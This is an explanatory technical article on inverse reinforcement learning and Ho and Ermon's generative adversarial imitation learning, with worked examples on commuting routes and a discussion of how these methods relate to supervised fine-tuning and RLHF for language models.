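# Inverse reinforcement learning and Ho and Ermon's imitation-learning framework in language-model alignment

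## What do imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning try to do?

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods that train a system to do a task from examples of someone else doing it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which belongs to this family, uses the examples to infer a reward, a numerical statement of what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. The system can then learn to pursue that reward. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) divides the field into methods that replicate behaviour and methods that learn the objective behind it. In 2016 Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon proved that inferring a reward and then optimising it amounts to matching the demonstrator's behaviour. Researchers have since applied their result to language models, where the examples are pieces of text.

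### States, actions and rewards

A commuter's drive to work can illustrate the basic terms. The *state* is the junction the car has reached, and an *action* is the choice of a road out of it. A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state, such as taking the bypass at the roundabout nine times out of ten. The *reward* is a number attached to each step. If the commuter cares only about time, the reward could be minus the number of minutes that stretch of road takes. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the whole trip, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. If the trip has two stretches of 6 and 10 minutes, and γ is 0.9, the return is −6 + 0.9 × (−10) = −15.

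Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known reward and searches, largely by trial and error, for the policy with the highest expected return. Gleave and Toyer (2022) note that it is often easier to write a reward that captures the overall objective than to write the policy. But the designer still has to specify that reward, and Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) warn in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that an optimiser can exploit a carelessly written one in ways the designer did not want.

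### Copying the expert

Behaviour cloning uses no reward. It treats the demonstrations as a labelled dataset, in which each state is an input and the demonstrator's action is its label. (The literature calls the demonstrator the *expert*, regardless of skill.) Training looks for the policy π that maximises the average of log π(a | s) over the recorded pairs of state s and expert action a. This is supervised learning, and it worked early. In the ALVINN project of 1988, a neural network with a single hidden layer of five units learned to steer a vehicle from camera images, and Osa and colleagues credit the system with driving across North America.

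The classical worry about cloning is that errors compound. Suppose a cloned policy takes a wrong turn at 1% of junctions. It will complete only about 37% of 100-junction trips without an error (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). After an error, the car is on a street where the expert never drove, so the 1% rate no longer applies. Further errors become more likely, and each can take the car further from the training data. Gammelli and colleagues describe this as covariate shift, a mismatch between the situations in training and those in use. One remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), lets the learner drive, asks the expert for the right action in each state the learner reached, adds those answers to the dataset and trains again. It works well but requires an expert to be available during training.

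A cloned policy is also of little help when roadworks close the bypass, because a record of the expert's turns does not show which other route to take. With a reward that favours fast roads and few turns, the system can plan a new route. This ability to replan is the main argument for inferring the reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that the field of reinforcement learning presupposes that the reward is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

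### Inferring the reward

In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the basic problem of finding a reward that a given optimal behaviour optimises. For a world with finitely many states, they characterised every such reward by a list of linear inequalities, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* sets out. Each inequality requires the expert's action to lead to a future at least as valuable as the one a particular alternative would lead to.

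Too many rewards satisfy these inequalities. Even a reward of zero everywhere does, because it makes all policies equally good and the expert's therefore optimal. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy a key issue and dealt with it by adding preferences of their own. Among the rewards that satisfy the inequalities, their method picks one that gives the widest gap between the expert's action and the next best, with a penalty on large rewards so that only a few states have a nonzero reward. Linear programming solves the resulting problem efficiently. These preferences are heuristics, and nothing in the expert's behaviour supports them over others.

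To get around this difficulty, Abbeel and Ng assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known *features* of the state, such as whether the car has just hit something or is in the middle lane, with unknown weights. A policy's expected return is then the same weighted sum of its *feature expectations*, the average discounted total of each feature under that policy. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same expected return whatever the weights are. If their feature expectations differ by at most ε and the weights have length at most 1, their expected returns differ by at most ε. A learner that closely matches the expert's feature expectations can thus do about as well as the expert without learning the expert's weights.

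Numbers make this plainer. Suppose three routes lead to the office, and leave out discounting.

| Route | Fast road (km) | Turns | Expert's trips out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Middle route | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Through town | 0 | 6 | 2 |

The expert averages 7 km of fast road and 3.2 turns per trip. A learner that takes the bypass seven times in ten and drives through town the other three never uses the middle route, but it has the same averages. If the true reward is one point per kilometre of fast road minus two points per turn, both drivers score 7 − 6.4 = 0.6 per trip, and they would tie under any other weights.

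Abbeel and Ng's algorithm finds a matching policy by alternating between two steps. The first finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. The second runs reinforcement learning on those weights and adds the resulting policy to the collection. The algorithm stops when no weights give the expert a margin above ε, at which point some mixture of the collected policies matches the expert closely enough. Abbeel and Ng proved that this takes a limited number of rounds and that the number of demonstrations it needs depends on the number of features, not the number of states. The guarantee depends heavily on the feature list, because if the expert cares about something that no feature records, the learner can match every feature average and still do worse than the expert. Ho and Ermon's algorithm, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL),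 keeps the alternation but replaces the hand-picked features with a trained classifier.

Matching averages leaves open which of the many matching behaviours to choose, as the commuter example shows. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settled this with a principle from statistics: among all distributions over paths that match the expert's features, take the one with the greatest entropy, which is to say the one that commits to nothing beyond the match. That distribution has a simple form. The probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward,

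P(path) = exp(reward of path) / Z,

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and a path with one more unit of reward is about 2.7 times as likely. Fitting the weights means maximising the probability of the demonstrated paths, and the gradient turns out to be the expert's feature averages minus the learner's, so training stops when the two agree.

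Maximum entropy assigns 55.4% of trips to the bypass, 29.2% to the middle route and 15.4% to the town. Each route is 1.9 times as likely as the next, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.64. A weight of 0.128 per kilometre of fast road produces that gap. A penalty of 0.32 per turn, with no weight on fast road, produces the same gap because the two features vary together on this map, so the reward remains ambiguous even though maximum entropy selects a single behaviour.

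Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles over a network of about 300,000 road segments. On 7,403 held-out trips, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. The overlap was 72.4% for the fastest route and 77.7% for the best competing IRL method. Most of the gain over the fastest route therefore seems to have come from learning a reward, with the maximum-entropy form adding about one percentage point. The exponential formula is exact only when each action has only one possible outcome, so Ziebart and colleagues had to approximate when outcomes were random.

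### Training a language model

Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe text generation as a decision process in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. Each action has only one possible outcome. If the state is "The color of the sky" and the action is "is", the next state is always "The color of the sky is". The language model is the policy. Only the reward is missing, because nothing in the text itself scores the result.

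Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, describes several stages of training. *Pretraining* trains the model to predict the next token in text, often using between 5 and 50 trillion tokens. The pretrained model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. The next stage, *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), is behaviour cloning with tokens as actions. It trains the model on prompts paired with good responses, raising the log-probability of each response token given the prompt and the tokens before it.

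The next stage in the classic recipe is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare two responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the *reward model*, is trained to give the preferred one the higher score. Training assumes that the probability of one response beating another is σ(its score minus the other's score), where σ is the logistic function, so equal scores give a probability of 50% and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a *policy-gradient* algorithm adjusts the language model to make responses with above-average scores more probable and the others less probable. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 made this sequence standard. It used roughly 10,000 demonstrations and 100,000 comparisons.

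Since then much of the computing effort has moved to *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), which drops the reward model wherever a program can check the answer, by running tests on code or comparing a final number. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of responses to one prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. That average serves as the baseline, so GRPO does not need the extra network that older policy-gradient methods train to predict the expected reward.

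A reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, and a policy that chases its score too hard can drift into text that nobody would prefer. RLHF therefore maximises the score minus a penalty, β × KL(π ‖ π_ref), where π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen reference copy (usually the SFT model) and β sets how strongly the penalty pulls. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, defined for two distributions P and Q over outputs y as

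KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log( P(y) / Q(y) ).

It is the average of log P(y) − log Q(y) over outputs y drawn from P. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping P and Q generally changes its value.

The order matters in imitation. The *forward* divergence puts the expert first, and the *reverse* puts the learner first. For example, an expert might answer a question in one of two good styles, each 49.5% of the time, and give a garbled answer the remaining 1%. One learner uses the first style 98% of the time and produces each of the other two outcomes 1% of the time. Another produces each of the three outcomes a third of the time. The even learner is closer to the expert under the forward divergence (0.36 against 1.59, in natural logarithms), which penalises a learner for rarely doing what the expert often does. The narrow learner is closer under the reverse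 divergence (0.63 against 0.91), which penalises output the expert would rarely produce. Behaviour cloning and SFT minimise the forward divergence. The RLHF penalty has the form of the reverse divergence, with the reference model in the expert's place.

### Why start from demonstrations?

People sometimes find it easier to judge behaviour than to demonstrate it. Nobody can supply the joint movements for a simulated robot's backflip, but most people can pick the better of two attempts. Lambert gives this as a reason for RLHF, since many objectives are easy to judge but hard to write as an exact reward. For tasks that people already do well, demonstrations are easier to provide. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently, but they did not believe they could confidently write down a reward for driving well. The reward would have to specify exactly how to trade off following distance, speed, lane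 changes and pedestrian safety. In their experience, engineers adjusted such trade-offs by hand until the behaviour looked right.

What people want from a language model is also hard to capture in a reward function. Sun and van der Schaar list helpfulness, harmlessness and the quality of a summary as examples. A nurse can write a good reply to a frightened patient in a few minutes, but probably couldn't say how many points of warmth would make up for one omitted side effect, even though the reply already contains a workable compromise between warmth and completeness.

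## What did Ho and Ermon prove, and how does their algorithm work?

The early IRL methods reach a policy slowly and indirectly, because they must run reinforcement learning again each time they revise the inferred reward. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) worked out which policy this process produces, then built an algorithm that searches for it directly. They write in terms of *cost*, which is reward with the sign reversed, so a good policy has a low cost.

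### The occupancy measure

The *occupancy measure* of a policy π records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted:

ρ_π(s, a) = π(a | s) × Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π).

Here P(sₜ = s | π) is the probability of being in state s after t steps under π. Suppose a commute begins at a roundabout, where the driver joins the bypass with probability 0.9 and the town road with probability 0.1, then follows the chosen road to the office. Each road has two stretches. With γ = 0.9, the first stretch of bypass has occupancy 0.9 and the first stretch of town road 0.1. The second stretches come one step later, so their occupancies are multiplied by γ, giving 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the bypass and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the town road.

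A policy's expected discounted cost is the sum of each occupancy multiplied by its cost. If the bypass takes 6 minutes and then 10, and the town road 4 minutes and then 20, the sum is 0.9 × 6 + 0.81 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.09 × 20 = 15.7. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same expected cost under any cost function on states and actions, without anyone having to choose features first.

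Division recovers the policy from its occupancy measure:

π(a | s) = ρ(s, a) / Σ ρ(s, a′),

where the sum runs over all actions a′ in state s. At the roundabout this gives 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9. Ho and Ermon take from earlier work by Syed, Bowling and Schapire the result that each valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, so a search over policies can become a search over occupancy measures. The exchange makes the mathematics much easier. Expected cost is a simple weighted sum of occupancies, but it is a tangled function of the policy, because changing one turn changes which junctions come later. Valid occupancy measures also obey linear rules. None of the numbers is negative, and the total for a state equals the chance of starting there plus γ times the flow into it.

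The division becomes 0/0 in any state that the policy never visits. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026) prove in *Matching Multiple Experts* that equal occupancy measures force two policies to agree only on the states they visit. For example, demonstrations from an expert driver who never gets lost don't show how to find the way back. This doesn't matter for a single learner that matches the expert exactly, because it never gets lost either. With several players it can matter. Bergerault and colleagues describe a two-player game in which the learners match the experts' occupancy exactly but are still far from equilibrium, because one player could gain by moving into states the experts never reached.

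When a single learner matches the expert only approximately, matching occupancy has a better worst-case guarantee than cloning. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and occupancies are rescaled to add up to one. Bergerault and colleagues note that a total occupancy error of ε then lowers the return by at most ε/(1 − γ), while an average cloning error of ε lowers it by at most ε/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99, these bounds are 100ε and 10,000ε, though cloning often does far better than its bound.

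### The theorem

Ho and Ermon define reinforcement learning as the search for a policy with low cost and high entropy:

RL(c) = argmin over π of −H(π) + E_π[c(s, a)].

"Argmin" means the policy that minimizes the expression, and E_π[c(s, a)] is the expected total discounted cost of following π. H(π) is the *causal entropy*, the expected discounted sum of −log π(a | s), which is larger when the policy's choices are more random. Using causal entropy extends the maximum-entropy principle of Ziebart and colleagues to environments with random outcomes.

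The IRL step runs in the other direction, from the expert's policy π_E to a cost:

IRL_ψ(π_E) = argmax over c of −ψ(c) + [min over π of −H(π) + E_π[c(s, a)]] − E_{π_E}[c(s, a)].

For a candidate cost c, the term in square brackets is the best score any policy could achieve. The last term subtracts the expert's cost. IRL finds the c that makes the expert compare as well as possible with the best competing policy. Ho and Ermon allow every function of state and action as a candidate. This would overfit badly on a finite set of demonstrations, so they add the *regulariser* ψ, a convex function that assigns a penalty to each candidate.

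Their central result describes what comes out when reinforcement learning follows IRL:

RL(IRL_ψ(π_E)) = argmin over π of −H(π) + ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E).

The left side is the detour. On the right there is no separate search for a reward, only a policy whose occupancy measure ρ_π should be close to the expert's, ρ_E. The function ψ* measures the distance. It is the *convex conjugate* of ψ:

ψ*(x) = max over c of Σ c(s, a) x(s, a) − ψ(c).

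(Strictly, it is a supremum, which the expression may approach without reaching.) When x = ρ_π − ρ_E, the sum is the learner's expected cost minus the expert's. So ψ* is the largest value this difference can take, over all cost functions, after subtracting each function's penalty.

A problem with one state, one decision and two actions, A and B, is small enough to check by hand. The expert picks A 80% of the time and the learner 50%, so ρ_π − ρ_E is −0.3 for A and +0.3 for B. Let ψ(c) be half the sum of the squared costs. The conjugate is then half the sum of the squared differences, 0.09, and the cost that attains it is −0.3 for A and +0.3 for B, so the action the learner overuses gets the higher cost. Directly minimising −H(π) + ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) gives a learner that picks A about 60% of the time. IRL followed by reinforcement learning gives the same result. IRL returns costs of about −0.2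 for A and +0.2 for B, and reinforcement learning on those costs picks A with probability σ(0.4) ≈ 0.60. Both methods fall short of 80% because the entropy term favours an even split and ψ penalises the larger costs needed to offset it.

The proof treats the problem as a game between two players. One chooses an occupancy measure and wants a certain quantity to be small, and the other chooses a cost function and wants it large. The quantity is

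L(ρ, c) = −H(ρ) − ψ(c) + Σ c(s, a)(ρ(s, a) − ρ_E(s, a)),

where H(ρ) is the entropy of the policy that belongs to ρ. For a fixed cost, L is bowl-shaped in ρ, and for a fixed ρ it is dome-shaped in the cost. In such a game it makes no difference who moves first, and there is a *saddle point*, a pair (ρ, c) from which neither player gains by moving alone. IRL finds the saddle point's cost. Minimising −H(π) + ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) finds its occupancy measure. It remains to show that reinforcement learning on the saddle point's cost leads to that same occupancy measure and not to some other one that does equally well. The entropy term settles this, because it makes the bowl strictly curved, and a strictly curved bowl has a single lowest point. Without entropy, several policies could tie under the inferred cost, and some of them might look nothing like the expert.

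The proof assumes finitely many states and actions and perfect optimisation, so the theorem can guide work with neural networks in continuous environments but does not guarantee the same result there.

In optimisation terms, matching the expert is the *primal* problem and IRL is its *dual*. The inferred cost function assigns a value to each state-action pair so that the learner's best choice matches the expert's behaviour. Anyone who only wants a policy that behaves like the expert in the same environment doesn't need to infer the cost function. The theorem compares policies within one environment, so it has no bearing on the argument that a reward lets a system replan.

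### Three choices of regulariser

If ψ is constant, every cost function is equally acceptable. Even the slightest mismatch between ρ_π and ρ_E can then be given an unlimited cost, so ψ* is infinite unless the two are equal, and the learner has to match the expert exactly. Although this is the simplest case in theory, it is unworkable in practice. A finite set of demonstrations covers only a tiny fraction of the possible state-action pairs. The rest have a recorded occupancy of zero, so exact matching would prevent the learner from ever visiting them, even if they are missing only by chance. Exact matching also imposes one constraint per pair, which is far too many in a large environment.

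Ho and Ermon recover the older methods by setting ψ to zero for costs in a chosen class and to infinity for all others. If the class consists of weighted sums of features whose weight vector has length at most 1, ψ* is the distance between the learner's feature averages and the expert's, which Abbeel and Ng's method reduces. This approach scales well, but a small class may not contain any cost that explains the expert's behavior. For the commuter who matches the expert's averages but never takes the middle route, ψ* is zero, so it doesn't penalize the difference in routes.

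Ho and Ermon's own regulariser, ψ_GA, allows any cost function that is negative everywhere. Its penalty is the expert's expected value of g(c(s, a)), where

g(x) = −x − log(1 − eˣ).

This function is lowest at x ≈ −0.69, rises slowly as x becomes more negative and grows without limit as x approaches zero. It therefore heavily penalizes cost functions that assign the expert's actions costs close to the upper limit of zero. Unlike a fixed list of features, the penalty adapts to each dataset, because it is an average over the expert's own data.

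The reason for this odd-looking formula is its conjugate. Song, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, write it as

ψ*_GA(ρ_π − ρ_E) = max over D of E_{π_E}[log D(s, a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s, a))].

The right side is the score of the best possible classifier, or *discriminator*, at telling the expert's actions from the learner's. D(s, a) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the state-action pair (s, a) came from the expert. Each discriminator corresponds to a cost function, c = log(1 − D), so training the classifier is the same task as finding the cost function that most favors the expert over the learner.

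The best classifier's score equals the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* up to a constant. This is the KL divergence from the learner to the midpoint of the two occupancy measures plus the KL divergence from the expert to that midpoint. It is zero only when learner and expert match, it is symmetric between them, and it stays finite even if one does things the other never does. *Generative adversarial networks* (GANs), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, train on the same objective. A generator network produces samples, and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real data. In GAIL, the policy replaces the generator and the demonstrations replace the real data.

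### The GAIL loop

GAIL starts from a set of expert trajectories, a policy network and a discriminator network, and repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record what it does.
2. Take a gradient step on the discriminator, raising D on the expert's pairs of state and action and lowering it on the learner's.
3. Score the learner's pairs with the updated discriminator. For each action, add up the discounted scores from that point on, so that an action also gets credit for the states it leads to.
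4. Update the policy with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a policy-gradient method that limits the KL divergence between the old policy and the new one. The limit keeps a noisy gradient from throwing the policy far off course.

GAIL differs from behaviour cloning mainly because it adds up future scores, so it penalises even an ordinary-looking turn if it leads to a street where the expert never drove.

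For a fixed learner, the best discriminator is D = ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_π). In the two-action problem, when the expert picks A 80% of the time and the learner picks it 50% of the time, D is 0.8/1.3 ≈ 0.62 for A and 0.2/0.7 ≈ 0.29 for B. The reward in the table is log D.

| Learner picks A | D for A | D for B | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.62 | 0.29 | −0.49 | −1.25 |
| 70% | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.63 | −0.92 |
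| 80% | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.67 | −0.75 | −0.41 |

At first A earns a higher reward, so the learner picks it more often. The gap in reward shrinks as the learner approaches the expert, vanishes when they match and reverses if the learner overshoots. The reward only works because the discriminator keeps changing. A learner that kept optimising the rewards in the first row would eventually pick A every time, which the expert does not do. The final discriminator would not work as a fixed reward either, because it rewards everything equally. Osa and colleagues therefore hesitate to class GAIL as a full IRL method.

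Ho and Ermon define D the opposite way in their 2016 paper, as the probability that a pair came from the learner, and their policy minimises log D. When D is the probability that the pair came from the expert, as it is here, their reward becomes −log(1 − D). This reward is 0.96 for A and 0.34 for B in the first row, and 0.69 for both when the learner matches the expert. Other implementations, including the reinforcement-learning toolkit *Braxlines* (2021), use log D. Both rewards rank the actions the same way in every row and become equal for A and B at the same point, but −log(1 − D) is always positive and log D is always negative.

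The sign of the reward matters when the learner can affect how long an episode lasts. Positive rewards encourage it to prolong the episode and negative rewards encourage it to end early, regardless of what the expert did. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) identified this bias as a general problem in adversarial imitation and introduced a reward designed to remove it. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) reported that log D did poorly on a set of small arcade games. The researchers suspect that mostly negative rewards led the learner to finish games quickly. A language model also controls when its answer ends, so the choice of reward formula could affect the length of its answers.

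### The 2016 experiments

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a three-dimensional humanoid run. They trained an expert for each task by running TRPO on the task's true cost, then gave the learners only recorded trajectories of about 50 state–action pairs each. They compared GAIL with behaviour cloning and with two methods that restrict the cost to combinations of features, one based on Abbeel and Ng's feature matching and the other on a variant by Syed and Schapire. All the policies had the same architecture, and all the methods had the same amount of interaction with the environment, except cloning, which needs none.

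The table gives average scores on four of the harder tasks. Higher is better.

| Task and number of demonstrations | Expert | Cloning | Feature matching | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 4 | 3,571 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,614 |
| HalfCheetah, 4 | 4,463 | −494 | 734 | 4,516 |
| Ant, 25 | 4,228 | 3,236 | −5,122 | 4,133 |
| Humanoid, 80 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 10,201 |
| Humanoid, 240 | 9,575 | 5,661 | 5,192 | 10,362 |

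On a scale where random actions score 0 and the expert scores 1, GAIL scored at least 0.7 at almost every dataset size on these harder tasks. On Humanoid it matched the expert at every dataset size, while cloning stayed below 0.6 even with 240 demonstrations. Feature matching did well on Hopper but scored worse than random on Ant, as expected, since it depends on having the right features. Results were much closer on the three easiest tasks, and feature matching slightly beat GAIL in a few cases.

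Reacher, in which a simulated arm moves to a target, was the exception. A little data was enough to learn good actions directly on this task, and cloning sometimes beat GAIL. With four demonstrations, cloning scored −11.0 against the expert's −4.1, while GAIL scored −67.2, worse than random actions at −43.2. A small entropy bonus raised GAIL's score to −32.4. With 18 demonstrations, cloning reached −4.8 and the best version of GAIL reached −5.0.

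GAIL needs few demonstrations but a lot of interaction with the environment. On the Humanoid task, it trained for 1,500 rounds of 50,000 state–action pairs each, or 75 million pairs in total, to imitate an expert from as few as 4,000 demonstrated pairs. Ho and Ermon report that this was comparable to the interaction TRPO needed to train the experts using the true cost function. They suggested speeding up training by starting from a policy learned by behavioral cloning. Kostrikov and colleagues later reduced the interaction by an average factor of 10 by reusing experience from earlier versions of the policy. The problem is milder for language models because their environment only appends the chosen token to the text, and the computation goes into generating the responses.

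### Getting a reward back out

GAIL's discriminator has to change whenever the learner changes, because it estimates a ratio between the two. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, noticed that half of this ratio is often already known. Many generators can compute the probability q(τ) of their own output τ, where τ is a whole trajectory. The discriminator then only needs to learn the expert's half, and Finn and colleagues gave that half the maximum-entropy form of Ziebart and colleagues. Written with rewards, as Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) do in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the discriminator is

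D(τ) = p(τ) / (p(τ) + q(τ)), with p(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z.

R is a trainable reward and Z is again the normalising constant. Finn and colleagues proved that training this GAN is equivalent to maximum-entropy IRL with samples. The value of Z that minimises the discriminator's loss is a standard sampling estimate of the true constant. With that Z, the gradient of the loss with respect to the reward's parameters equals the gradient of the maximum-entropy IRL objective. The generator maximises the learned reward plus its own entropy.

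In the two-action problem, the best discriminator of this form has p = 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B no matter what the learner does. Setting Z to 1 gives rewards R of log 0.8 ≈ −0.22 for A and log 0.2 ≈ −1.61 for B. The learner trains on log D − log(1 − D), which equals R minus the log-probability of the learner's own action. This signal still falls to zero when the learner matches the expert, but R keeps its values and can be extracted from the discriminator. GAIL's unconstrained discriminator has no separate reward term.

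Language models can compute the probability of any text they produce, so they meet the requirement. Finn and colleagues acknowledge the objection that anyone who can compute these probabilities can maximise the likelihood of the demonstrations directly, as SFT does. They answer that the two approaches fail differently when the model is too small to represent the expert. Likelihood training minimises forward KL divergence, which leads the model to assign probability to outputs that fall between the expert's behaviours, and they expect these to include "nonsensical sentences". Adversarial training tends to produce plausible samples with less variety. They based this argument on theory and experience with robots, and ran no experiments on text. The argument weakens as models become large enough to fit their demonstrations.

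Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the idea into a practical algorithm, adversarial IRL (AIRL). They found that judging whole trajectories gave too noisy a signal. With 50 demonstrations on their version of the Ant task, the trajectory method scored 461 against GAIL's 1,359. AIRL therefore judges one step at a time:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s)).

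When the learner matches the expert, D is one half everywhere, so exp(f(s, a)) must equal the expert's probability of the action. The recovered reward is therefore f(s, a) = log π_E(a | s). This is a valid reward for the original environment, since maximising it together with entropy reproduces the expert's behaviour. But it only restates the expert's policy, so a driver with this reward would still earn points for turning towards the bypass after roadworks had closed it.

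Fu and colleagues trace the problem to *reward shaping*, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ can be any function of the state. Over a whole trip these additions cancel except for a term that depends on the starting point, so the best policy does not change and no one can tell from demonstrations whether the additions are there. If Φ is high near the office, for example, the driver gets a bonus for moving closer. When the reward depends on the state and action, that bonus is assigned to a particular turn, and the driver still gets it after the road layout changes and the turn leads elsewhere.

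AIRL's solution is to give the shaping a place of its own:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The function h can absorb the shaping, and g, which depends only on the state, is the reward to keep. Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward up to a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, outcomes are not random and the environment is sufficiently connected. The last condition means that a chain of linked states joins every state to every other, where two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step.

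Fu and colleagues tested the reward by changing the environment after training. In one task, a point had to reach a goal in a maze, and the opening in the wall moved from the left to the right. In the other, a four-legged robot that had learned to run lost the use of its two front legs. They trained a new policy on the reward AIRL recovered, but with GAIL they could only transfer the old policy.

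| Method | Changed maze | Disabled robot |
|---|---|---|
| New policy trained on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| AIRL, reward depends on the state only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, reward depends on state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAIL's old policy | −29.9 | −58.8 |

The state-only reward nearly matched the true reward in the maze and reached about 40% of the true reward's score on the disabled robot. The unrestricted reward did no better than copying in the maze and only slightly better on the robot, so the gain came from restricting the reward, not simply from having one. But the restriction lowers performance when the task stays the same. On the ordinary HalfCheetah task, state-only AIRL scored 892, compared with 1,840 for the unrestricted version and 1,643 for GAIL.

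AIRL's guarantee does not carry over to text. If the state is everything written so far, it already contains all the past actions, so requiring the reward to depend only on the state rules out very little. The linking condition also fails because each text has only one predecessor, the same text without its last token, so the only linked states are texts that differ in their last token alone. AIRL's discriminator can still be used to train a language model, but the proof that g is the true reward no longer applies.

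### Other divergences

The Jensen–Shannon divergence belongs to a large family, the *f-divergences*, each of which averages a convex function of the ratio ρ_E/ρ_π. Each gives a different formula for turning the discriminator's output into a reward. If ℓ is the logarithm of the ratio, GAIL's original reward is log(1 + e^ℓ), and AIRL's is ℓ, which corresponds to the reverse KL divergence. *f-IRL* (2020) notes that this correspondence holds for an ordinary discriminator but not strictly for AIRL as published. AIRL's discriminator compares exp(f) with the probability of an action instead of an occupancy, so the algorithm does not strictly minimise the reverse KL divergence.

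Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, used this family to ask why adversarial methods beat cloning. Cloning differs from those methods in using the forward KL divergence and in comparing actions only in states the expert visited, without trying to match the states themselves. To separate the effects of these two differences, they built FAIRL, an adversarial method that minimises the forward KL divergence between occupancy measures. They concluded that matching the expert's states is important in its own right.

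Their forward method has not worked well in practice. Its reward is −ℓ × e^ℓ. For the learner that picks A half the time, this gives −0.75 for A and +0.37 for B, which pushes the learner away from an expert who prefers A. Chirra and colleagues found that the method performed poorly on both their robot tasks and arcade games. They then had a language model propose and refine 200 reward formulas, judging each by how closely the trained policy matched the expert in one of the games. The best formula is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1 that gives almost no reward for actions far more typical of the learner than of the expert. It scored 12.5% higher than GAIL on that game and beat the older formulas on the other arcade games, but it corresponds to no f-divergence and so has no theoretical guarantee.

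## Is supervised fine-tuning already a form of inverse reinforcement learning?

Ho and Ermon's theorem covers any environment with finitely many states and actions, and text is among the simplest of these. When the learner is a language model, one version of inverse reinforcement learning has the same objective as supervised fine-tuning. Two research groups concluded in 2025 that every fine-tuned model therefore contains a reward, which developers could extract and optimise without collecting human preferences. The equivalence is sound, but the reward is just the model's own probabilities in another form, so any gain from optimising it needs another explanation.

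### Text as a tree

When the state is the prompt plus the text so far and the action is the next token, only one sequence of tokens leads to each state, so the states form a tree.

To illustrate the occupancy measure, suppose a language has only two tokens, A and B, and for a fixed prompt the expert writes AA 50% of the time, AB 30% and BA 20%. Without discounting, the occupancies are as follows.

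| Text so far | Next token | Occupancy | Probability of the token given the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | A | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| (nothing) | B | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| A | A | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| A | B | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| B | A | 0.2 | 1 |

Each occupancy is the probability of writing that text and then that token. The last three rows are therefore the probabilities of the three complete responses, so a learner with the same occupancies must write AA, AB and BA exactly as often as the expert does. Discounting also multiplies each entry by γ for every token already written (Cundy and Ermon, 2023, *SequenceMatch*), but the conclusion is the same.

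One of the classical arguments for adversarial imitation is weaker for text. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu found that in control tasks it helps to match the states the expert visits as well as the expert's actions. In text the states consist of earlier actions, so a model that matches the expert's choice of tokens also matches the states. Minimising the forward KL divergence between the expert's and the model's occupancy measures gives the ordinary SFT loss with a weight of γᵏ on the token that follows the first k. Cundy and Ermon derive this weighted loss as a limiting case of their method. The weights disappear when γ = 1. To differ from SFT on text, an imitation method has to use another divergence or change the actions available to the model.

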